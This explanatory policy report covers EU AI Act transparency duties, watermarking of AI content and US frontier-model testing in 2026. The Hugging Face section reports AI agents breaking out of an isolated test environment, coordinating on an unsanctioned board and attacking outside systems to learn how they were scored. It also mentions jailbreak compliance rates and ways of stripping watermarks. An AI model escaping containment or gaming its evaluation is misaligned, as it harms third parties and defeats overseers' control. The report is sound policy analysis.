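The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, it is the lower of the two. The Digital Omnibus extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the official definition of a medium-sized business. The table is based on the assumption that Alder and the retail chain are too large for either category.

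| Company | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| Large retail chain | €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Shoe shop | €4 million | €120,000 | €120,000 |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Before the Omnibus, the maximum fine for the small mid-cap in the table would have been €15 million, more than four times the current maximum. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

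These are maximums, and the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and whether the company cooperated. A shop that forgot the notice for a weekend should pay far less than one that instructed its chatbot to deny being a machine. The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For Alder, that would be up to about €274,000 a day (€2 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05).

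### Whether disclosure changes what people do

The best-known experiment on chatbot disclosure is now mainly of historical interest. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from human workers or a voice chatbot. When customers weren't told that the caller was a machine, the chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When they were told at the start of the call, purchase rates fell by almost 80 per cent.

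Customers found the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic when they were told it was a chatbot. The researchers found that companies could soften the effect by disclosing later, but Article 50(5) rules this out in the EU by requiring the notice by the first interaction. The result may not carry over to 2026, because the calls predate modern language models and people now have far more experience of talking to AI. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers with previous AI experience.

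More recent experiments on persuasion have found little or no effect from disclosure. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

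Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for written messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

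Disclosure seems to matter more when people want sympathy rather than arguments. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to accounts of their emotional experiences. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them, a difference that the wording didn't explain. People apparently value the idea that somebody has taken the trouble to understand them, and a companion app that hides that it is an AI takes advantage of this.

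*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who use AI in their work, rather than on chatbots. People who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than those who kept quiet about it, and people exposed by somebody else were trusted even less. An honest company may therefore lose trust by disclosing, while a dishonest rival keeps that trust until it is caught. This is a good reason to make the notice compulsory for both.

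So a notice is weak protection against a persuasive chatbot. If Alder Chat gives Daniel a well-argued but wrong reason to buy a particular pension, the label probably won't protect him. Article 50 is easier to defend as a right to know who or what one is dealing with. With that knowledge, Karim can decide how patient to be with a machine on the telephone, and Leila can decide how much a robot's displays of affection matter to her. Even for that purpose, the evidence is indirect, because these experiments tested single encounters rather than a label that people see every day for years.

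Scientists can continue this work in the EU without a disclosure notice. The European Commission gives the example of researchers studying whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. The exemption covers only systems whose sole purpose is research, so a bank could not withhold the notice from half its customers to measure how many more loans it would sell.

### Notice fatigue

People who see the same warning often enough stop reading it, as happens with cookie banners, and the same could happen with AI notices. If Alder Chat showed a pop-up at the start of every session, an office worker who opened it ten times a day would see about 2,200 pop-ups in a working year of 220 days. The pop-up would look the same even when it mattered, such as when she asked about a lump in her neck.

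The European Commission accepts this objection in part. It refers to "banner blindness" and asks companies to fit their notices to the context, with one prominent notice in ordinary cases and reminders in riskier ones. This is better than a fixed timetable for every product. But the Commission undermines this approach by reading the "obvious" exception narrowly. That reading puts notices on products that nearly everyone already recognises as AI, so people get used to ignoring notices.

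A different objection concerns companion apps. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that many users of these apps already know they are talking to software, and that repeated reminders may distress people who have nobody else to talk to. The Commission expects companion apps to give reminders because users may become attached or dependent. Both concerns are plausible, and the right answer may differ between a lonely adult who understands the product and a child who doesn't.

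The guidelines allow companies to respond to such differences. Alder could give Leila regular reminders in simple language, and give an adult user a permanent label and an honest answer to any question about what the robot is. If a user mentioned suicide, Alder could show a crisis line before any reminder about AI. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines in light of experience and can change them without amending the Act, so companies' obligations could change fairly quickly in response to evidence on which reminders help.

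## EU marking and labelling of AI content, from August 2026

Only people who use a chatbot see its notice, but the pictures and articles it produces can reach people who never used it. Article 50(2) of the AI Act therefore requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. These marks work less well when someone tries to remove them, and they are weakest in plain text. Articles 50(3) and 50(4) require deployers to tell people about emotion recognition, deepfakes and some AI-written texts.

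The duties did not all start on the same day:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice, Article 50(1) | Provider | 2 August 2026, for old and new systems |
| Marking, Article 50(2), for systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | Provider | Launch |
| Marking, Article 50(2), for systems already on the market | Provider | 2 December 2026 |
| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
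| Labels on deepfakes and certain texts, Article 50(4) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the Digital Omnibus's four-month delay, to December, covers only marking and detection, not the chatbot notice. A chatbot that has produced text and pictures since 2024 therefore needed its notice from 2 August 2026 and marks on its output by 2 December.

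### What providers have to mark

The duty covers audio, images, video and text, including work that mixes human and AI material. Providers must both mark the content and make it detectable, so one that marks every image but gives nobody a way to read the mark doesn't comply.

The Act exempts standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the user's material, and systems authorised by law to fight crime. The guidelines also exclude very short outputs, source code and messages that only machines read. The table shows how the European Commission treats some ordinary tasks.

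| What the AI does | Mark needed? |
|---|---|
| Corrects the grammar of a letter | No |
| Translates an article | No |
| Summarises an article | Yes |
| Blurs a face or removes red-eye | No |
| Removes a person from a photo, changing its meaning | Yes |
| Imitates a particular person's voice | Yes |
| Writes a program, including the comments in the code | No |
| Writes a one-word label | No |

The exemption for source code is the Commission's interpretation; the Act refers only to "text". *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) treats code as subject to the same duty as other text. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since people rarely mistake code for a witness's account or a news report, but a court could disagree.

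Some industrial uses are exempt too, if the output is strictly technical, stays inside the organisation and reaches only a limited group of professionals. A video game that generates scenes in real time may also leave them unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible, the game doesn't record the scenes and players know that AI generates them.

### What deployers have to disclose

Article 50(3) applies to businesses that use AI to infer emotions or intentions from people's biometric data, or to sort people into groups by that data. If the shoe shop in Lyon installs a camera that estimates customers' ages from their faces, it needs a notice that customers can see before the camera scans them. The notice doesn't have to explain the purpose, although data protection law may require that. Displaying a notice doesn't make a prohibited use lawful, and the Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces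 and schools.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes. The Act's definition refers to content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events, but the Commission's guidelines also include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented train crash would count, while a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. This reading stretches the word "existing", but a narrower one would leave out many convincing fakes. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. An advertisement can be a deepfake if AI makes the product look better than it is.

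People must be able to see or hear the label without special software, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's invisible mark. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a less intrusive disclosure. For example, a film's producers could disclose in the opening credits that it includes an AI-generated copy of a dead actor. If a work is both creative and informative, the normal rule applies.

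The label is least likely to appear on fakes that people make for fun. A teenager who makes a fake video of a teacher as a joke is probably not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A platform that only hosts the video isn't a deployer either. Other laws may still apply to both.

AI-written text needs a label if a deployer publishes it to inform the public about a matter of public interest. A newspaper's AI-written summary of a council decision would need a label, but a fantasy novel or a summary that a chatbot shows to one user would not. The newspaper can leave out the label if somebody takes editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The reviewer must check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The newspaper loses the exception if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has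 approved the text.

Readers therefore can't infer from a missing label that a human wrote an article, since AI may have written all of it before an editor checked it. The exception makes sense if the main concern is unchecked information, but it doesn't help readers who want to know whether a person or AI wrote the text.

### Marks in files, pictures and sound

A provider can record in a picture file, alongside the pixels, that AI made the picture, then sign the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and changing the record invalidates it. The main open standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and camera makers use it too.

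The signature protects the record against forgery but not against removal. A screenshot copies the pixels without the record, and many social networks remove the record when users upload a file. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a picture is genuine.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the content itself. In a simple version, the provider slightly changes the brightness of selected pixels. On a scale from 0 to 255, nobody will notice a change from 200 to 201, but a detector programmed with the locations of those pixels can read the pattern. Compressing the picture can destroy such small differences. Sturdier methods place the pattern in broader features that compression preserves, or build it into the random noise from which an image generator starts. Audio watermarks also change the sound in ways listeners don't notice.

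A detector can miss a watermark after someone crops or rotates a picture, speeds up a recording, or re-records it from a loudspeaker. An attacker can also remove the watermark by regenerating the content with another AI model, or copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated.

### Why text is hardest

Providers can mark plain text by leaving a statistical pattern in the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust and nowhere to attach a signed record. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several next words would be equally good, such as "overcast" and "grey", a secret key and the preceding words determine which one the model uses.

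In a simplified version with one round, the model draws two candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities. The key gives each word a value of 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher value becomes the next word. If the candidates are different words, the chosen one has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only when both do. If the model draws the same word twice, there is no choice to make, and the chance of a 1 is only one in two.

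Suppose the candidates differ 40 per cent of the time in prose but 4 per cent of the time in code, where usually only one word will work. The expected shares of 1s are:

- prose: 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 60 per cent;
- code: 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.50 = 51 per cent.

Text without the watermark would average 50 per cent. The detector counts the 1s and flags a text if the count is above a threshold, which in this example is set to wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unmarked texts.

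| Length in words | 1s needed for an alarm (approx.) | Expected in marked prose | Expected in marked code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 60 | 51 |
| 400 | 223 | 240 | 204 |
| 1,000 | 537 | 600 | 510 |

The typical prose passage falls just short at 100 words and passes easily at 400. The code still falls short at 1,000 words. Real systems use more rounds and work with tokens rather than whole words, but they have the same difficulty with short or predictable text.

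Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on the openly available models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector detected 39 per cent of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent of those of 400 tokens. On code, it did little better than chance. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

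This version of the watermark did little harm to the text. On answers to 500 questions, it had no more effect on quality than rerunning the model with a different random starting point. On 364 programming problems, it did not measurably change one model's share of correct programs and reduced the other's by about three percentage points. The detection rates may not carry over to commercial products, which use other models and settings and perhaps better detectors.

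Even a small false-alarm rate matters when few of the texts come from the model. Suppose a university checks 10,000 answers of 400 tokens and Alder Chat wrote 100 of them. At the measured rates, the detector would find about 57 of those 100 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so most of the accused students would be innocent. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer students but miss more of the answers Alder Chat wrote.

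A mark also doesn't prove who wrote a text. A student who wrote an essay and asked a chatbot to rework it may get back marked text, while one who copied a whole essay from the chatbot can probably remove the mark by having another model paraphrase it.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models. The new code normally requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. The watermark may survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none.

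The Code expects a watermark on plain text longer than 200 tokens. At that length, Nemecek and colleagues' detector missed 61 per cent of the watermarked prose. The Code acknowledges that watermarks may be less reliable in plain text, so signatories may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. Other detection tools must be free and open to the public if the public may see the content, although smaller providers may charge for very heavy use.

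Signatories must also:

- test their marks before launch against common changes, such as compression, cropping and paraphrasing, and against deliberate attacks;
- preserve the metadata marks on material that users upload, where technically feasible;
- prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, although for open-source systems it is enough to advise against it;
- make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

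Until the detectors work together, someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try one company's tool after another. Providers can solve this with a shared service, a common way to query all the detectors, or a public identifier in the content that shows which detector to use.

The Code's main weakness is that it sets no maximum error rate. Signatories have to show that errors are low, but for now they can use their own benchmarks. In April 2026 the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) criticised how the second draft handled privacy, records of a file's origin, openly available models and public reporting. The final text requires signatories to document their compliance but doesn't expressly require them to publish their test results.

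For deployers, the Code specifies a label with the letters "AI" as its main element, and the EU offers free icons. People must be able to see the label without clicking. In a video it should appear at the start and again after interruptions, and an audio deepfake should begin with a short spoken disclaimer. In user tests, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer than those without one.

### Signatories and everyone else

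The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate. Signatories can therefore rely on its measures to show that they comply, although signing isn't conclusive proof.

About 190 organisations had signed the code on marking and labelling by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) later listed 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, with some organisations on both lists. The providers include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta also signed, although it had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models a year earlier.

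As with the code for general-purpose models, a company that doesn't sign this code must show that its own methods are adequate and may receive more requests for information. Authorities in different countries will assess its methods individually.

### What audits have found

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) provides the best baseline from before the duty applied. The researchers asked 50 widely used image generators for a picture of a PhD student and a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the files, the providers' documentation and any available code for signs of marking.

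The study found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38 per cent), though five of these marked only some images. Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used invisible watermarks, including one that used both. Only four systems (8 per cent) automatically put a visible label on the deepfake. Another five had labels that users could switch off or avoid by paying.

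Eight of the ten companies that used their own models in their own products marked their images. Many smaller services ran on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, whose software included a watermarking tool, but Rijsbosch and colleagues often found no watermark in the services' images. The audit may have missed some secret watermarks, since outsiders can't detect them without the right tool. Even so, it suggests that marks are often lost between the model and the product. Article 50(2) addresses this by making the system's provider responsible for marking, even if another company built the model.

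Anthropic has published details of its marking since August 2026, and by early December its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain settings that control how the model chooses words. Anyone can check a file's signed record with a free tool. The text detector, however, is in private preview for eligible organisations and some business customers, so a school may be able to check a pupil's essay when the pupil can't.

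The Code allows that restriction, but it is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which say that people exposed to the content should have a means of detection. The restriction also makes the company's claims harder to check. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key and use it to trace a text to a customer, and that outsiders couldn't tell. They found no evidence that Anthropic does this. Regulators can request access to signatories' marking and detection systems, but the public has to trust the company or the regulator.

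### What "technically feasible" excuses

Article 50(2) requires marks to work accurately, withstand common changes and attacks, and be readable across different systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. It doesn't require marks that nobody can remove. A determined forger can defeat many marks, and critics reasonably ask why companies should have to add them.

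That limit excuses a provider whose text watermark doesn't survive a complete rewrite, because no available method reliably does, but not a provider that leaves out the watermark altogether. Many people share AI content without trying to hide where it came from, and marks can help platforms and fact-checkers identify that content. Marks will do much less against organised disinformation, since the people behind it can strip them or run an open model that doesn't add them.

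The European Commission judges feasibility objectively, so a small company can't claim that a method is infeasible just because its own engineers can't build it. The Commission considers cost separately and gives it most weight where a mark would bring little benefit, as in a car's navigation system whose output never leaves the car. The provider of a public image generator has a weaker argument about cost, because open-source watermarking tools already exist.

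Text is harder to mark for companies that build on somebody else's model, because the watermark has to influence each word as the model generates it. The travel agency can't easily add a watermark to finished replies from Alder-1, so it depends on Alder to provide one. Anthropic's watermark also covers text that other companies obtain through its programming interface, so they don't have to add their own. If Alder offered no watermark, the agency would still be responsible for marking its assistant's replies and might have to switch to a model that has one.

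## The missing US federal testing mandate, 2025 to December 2026

No US federal law requires a company to test a general-purpose AI model before releasing it, but federal law does require review of some medical AI before sale, and the White House requires agencies to test the AI they use for important decisions. For models such as Alder-1, the government relied on voluntary testing agreements, an executive order and, from September 2026, an accord with six companies. Even so, export controls took two Anthropic models offline for several weeks in summer 2026.

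### Medical devices, government agencies and consumer law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before companies can sell them. If Alder wanted to sell software that looks for lung tumours in X-rays, it would need the agency's permission first. Most AI devices go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For X-ray software, that often means comparing the software's findings with those of radiologists on past images. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

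The FDA can also authorise a plan for future changes. Alder could specify how it will retrain the software and which tests each new version must pass, then release updates within the plan without applying again. At least for a product with one narrow task, such plans partly address a common objection to approval before release, that AI changes too fast for it.

The FDA's authority depends on what the maker intends the product to do. Alder doesn't offer Alder Chat for diagnosing or treating disease, so the chatbot can generally answer an office worker's question about a lump in her neck without FDA review. The EU's 2021 proposal had much the same gap.

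Federal agencies have to test some of the AI they use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, set the rules in memo M-25-21 of April 2025. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, maintain human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using such systems.

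Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants Alder Chat to recommend which disability claims to reject. The department must first test the chatbot on that task. If Alder won't share the model or its training data, the department can give the chatbot sample claims and examine its answers. The test doesn't have to cover weapons or cyberattacks, and Alder can offer the same model to the public without waiting for the results. The department's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement with a written justification, and the memo exempts national security systems.

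For everyone else, the main federal law is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces after the fact. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to spot shoplifters without first testing its accuracy, leading staff to accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the complaint, had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

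In both cases the missing test was part of the alleged violation, so a careful company has a reason to test. But the FTC must show deception or substantial harm to consumers, and it usually can't seek a civil penalty for a first violation of the general ban, so it has little leverage over a model that might help someone make a weapon but hasn't yet harmed a customer.

### How CAISI gets access to models

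CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It made its access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and for the institute to suggest safety improvements.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main contact in government for testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Testing continued under the new name.

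CAISI needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but it can test any model whose weights are public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. By then anyone could have downloaded the model, so CAISI could warn users but couldn't affect the release.

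No statute requires the Commerce Department to keep CAISI. A bill from Republican senator Todd Young, S. 3952, would give the centre a legal basis and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The bill would protect the centre from being closed by a future commerce secretary, but it wouldn't require Alder to submit a model.

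### The June order and the August framework

President Trump was due to sign Executive Order 14409 on 21 May 2026, with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event. Newsday reported that he disliked what he saw in the text and said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

Earlier drafts of the order set 90 days of early access to advanced models, but the final order requests 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If Alder planned to give Alder-1 to its first trusted partners on 1 September, the government could have started testing on 3 June under the drafts, but under the final order it can start on 2 August if Alder agrees. That leaves 21 working days, about as long as the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations.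 This is probably enough time to find a serious problem, but not to fix it and test again.

The order is also mainly about cybersecurity. Besides the classified benchmark of hacking ability, it sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might therefore not count as a covered model.

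On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to end confusion over how the government would treat frontier models. The meeting produced the unpublished voluntary framework for government reviews. Nolan reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. Their complaint is reasonable, because a start-up can't prepare for a review when only its larger competitors have seen the rules.

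In September a coalition of groups asked the administration to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that Congress needs to see the framework to write safeguards into law, and that the public needs oversight of how the government reviews frontier models. The second argument is stronger, because secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether officials treat competing companies alike. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but that doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long a review takes or how a company can object.

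### How export controls delayed releases

The government had already shown that it could hold back a model without a testing law. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials assessed the model's capabilities.

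Export controls let the US government require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners, including, in some cases, foreigners inside the United States. A public chatbot has foreign users, so a restriction on foreign access can presumably force a company to withdraw the chatbot from everyone until the company can tell which users are foreign.

This power is harsher than anything in California's SB 53 and much less predictable. Executive Order 14409 does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, yet a developer that follows it can still have its product forced offline. Alder couldn't look up a test to pass or a deadline for officials to decide. The export rules are also designed to keep capabilities away from foreign adversaries, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that gives Americans dangerous advice or a model that escapes its developer's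 control.

### The Hugging Face break-in

During an OpenAI evaluation of AI agents' hacking abilities in July 2026, agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored.

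OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind the break-in had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four similar cases, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

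These incidents made the case for federal rules more urgent, but they don't straightforwardly support a rule on testing before release. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A law that gave the government access 45 days before release would not have covered a research model with no release date, and a poorly isolated government test could cause the same kind of accident. Rules on secure testing, internal use and quick reporting of incidents would have been more relevant.

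By mid-September, technology executives were asking for regulation, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump remained opposed and Congress had reached no consensus.

### What the 2026 bills would require

Members of both parties have proposed federal rules for frontier models, but they disagree about who should do the testing and what should happen to state laws. None of the bills, including the House's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), had become law by early December. The table compares the main proposals.

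| Proposal | Testing | What the government could do | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Companies publish how they assess catastrophic risk | Seek up to $1 million a day for violations | Displaces laws on model development for three years | House discussion draft, June |
| Warner-Schatz bill | New safety board gets access 45 days before release | Set enforceable standards and security controls | Not displaced, apparently | Blocked in the Senate, 29 September |
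| Senate negotiators' draft | Still under negotiation | Block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Unfinished draft |
| Cantwell's framework | Continuous testing by government and outside groups | Civil or criminal penalties possible | Undecided | Principles, October |
| Young's bill, S. 3952 | Voluntary standards | Offer tests, but not require them | Not its subject | Senate bill |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act on 4 June with four colleagues. Much of it is taken from SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold, the published safety framework and, with few changes, the definition of catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

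Under the federal version, Alder could owe up to $30 million if it broke its obligations for 30 days. In California, the maximum would be $1 million if the court treated the whole lapse as one violation. But even with the higher federal fine, Cedar, the rival that spends one afternoon on biological risks, might still comply despite its weak framework unless the final text set a minimum standard for the tests.

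The Warner-Schatz bill goes further. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable technical standards. Developers would need safety plans and would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). To launch on 1 September, Alder would have to provide access by 18 July and would lose the right to refuse that it has under the June order.

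The bill is less strict about reporting incidents. Developers would have 30 days, or 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. California normally allows 15 days. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours, whether or not national security is at stake. If Congress adopted Warner's deadlines and also displaced the state laws, as many Republicans want, companies would have more time to report most incidents.

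On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected, but his objection doesn't show how many senators support the bill. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States competed with China.

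Cruz has a point about concentrated power, but it is a better reason to amend the bill than to leave testing voluntary. The same department would write the standards and examine the models, and the summer's restrictions had shown how much unexplained decisions could hurt a company. But courts already review federal agencies' decisions, and legislators could add a fast appeal while keeping the 45-day access.

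Cruz is working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It appears to be the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a power would be the largest change in the table, because finding a danger is of limited use if the developer can release the model anyway. Its effect would depend on details such as how much evidence officials need, how quickly they must act and whether they can later remove a model they missed from the market.

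Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, is not part of those negotiations and published her own six-point framework on 7 October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models, including for agents that escape their test environments, and independent auditors would check compliance. Testing would be continuous rather than confined to the weeks before release. A committee aide said government experts might be best placed to test for help with nuclear or biological weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators.

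Of these proposals, Cantwell's best fits the Hugging Face incident, because continuous testing could cover a model that its developer uses only internally. It is also the furthest from being enforceable, since it has no legislative text and her staff have not yet settled the penalties.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley also wrote in September that models should undergo mandatory testing before deployment for national security reasons. The disagreement in Congress is therefore not simply between the two parties.

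### What the six companies signed

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the heads of Google, Nvidia and xAI.

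webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. It calls for four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
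2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three groups and oversees the repairs.

In the third layer, the auditor's task is to assess the company's controls, not to test its models. If Cedar's only control for biological risks is an afternoon of internal questions, an auditor could confirm that the questioning took place and that Cedar recorded the answers. The audit law in Illinois has the same weakness. The text allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, and a company that wanted serious scrutiny could hire one to attack the model directly, but it isn't required to.

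The Accord goes further than the promises of 2023 and 2024 by covering training, when a model can already do damage, and by making board members responsible for following up on problems. But its four layers omit two parts of the 2023 White House commitments, outside red-teaming before major releases and public reports on new models. They also omit the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks the company can't reduce enough.

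The Accord also has fewer signatories than the 2023 commitments, which fifteen companies joined. Amazon and Microsoft joined in 2023 but haven't signed the Accord.

The Accord has no outside enforcer. Mascellino notes that Trump said AI companies should police themselves. The highest authority in the text is the board committee, whose independence may be limited in practice. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

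Existing law might add some pressure. Several signatories are publicly traded, so false statements about their audits could mislead investors as well as customers. But this wouldn't help against a company that truthfully reported a superficial audit.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The Accord originally had no dates. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Officials from the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, which Stan lists. SpaceX took part on behalf of xAI, which it now owns.

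| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | How long the timetable can be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
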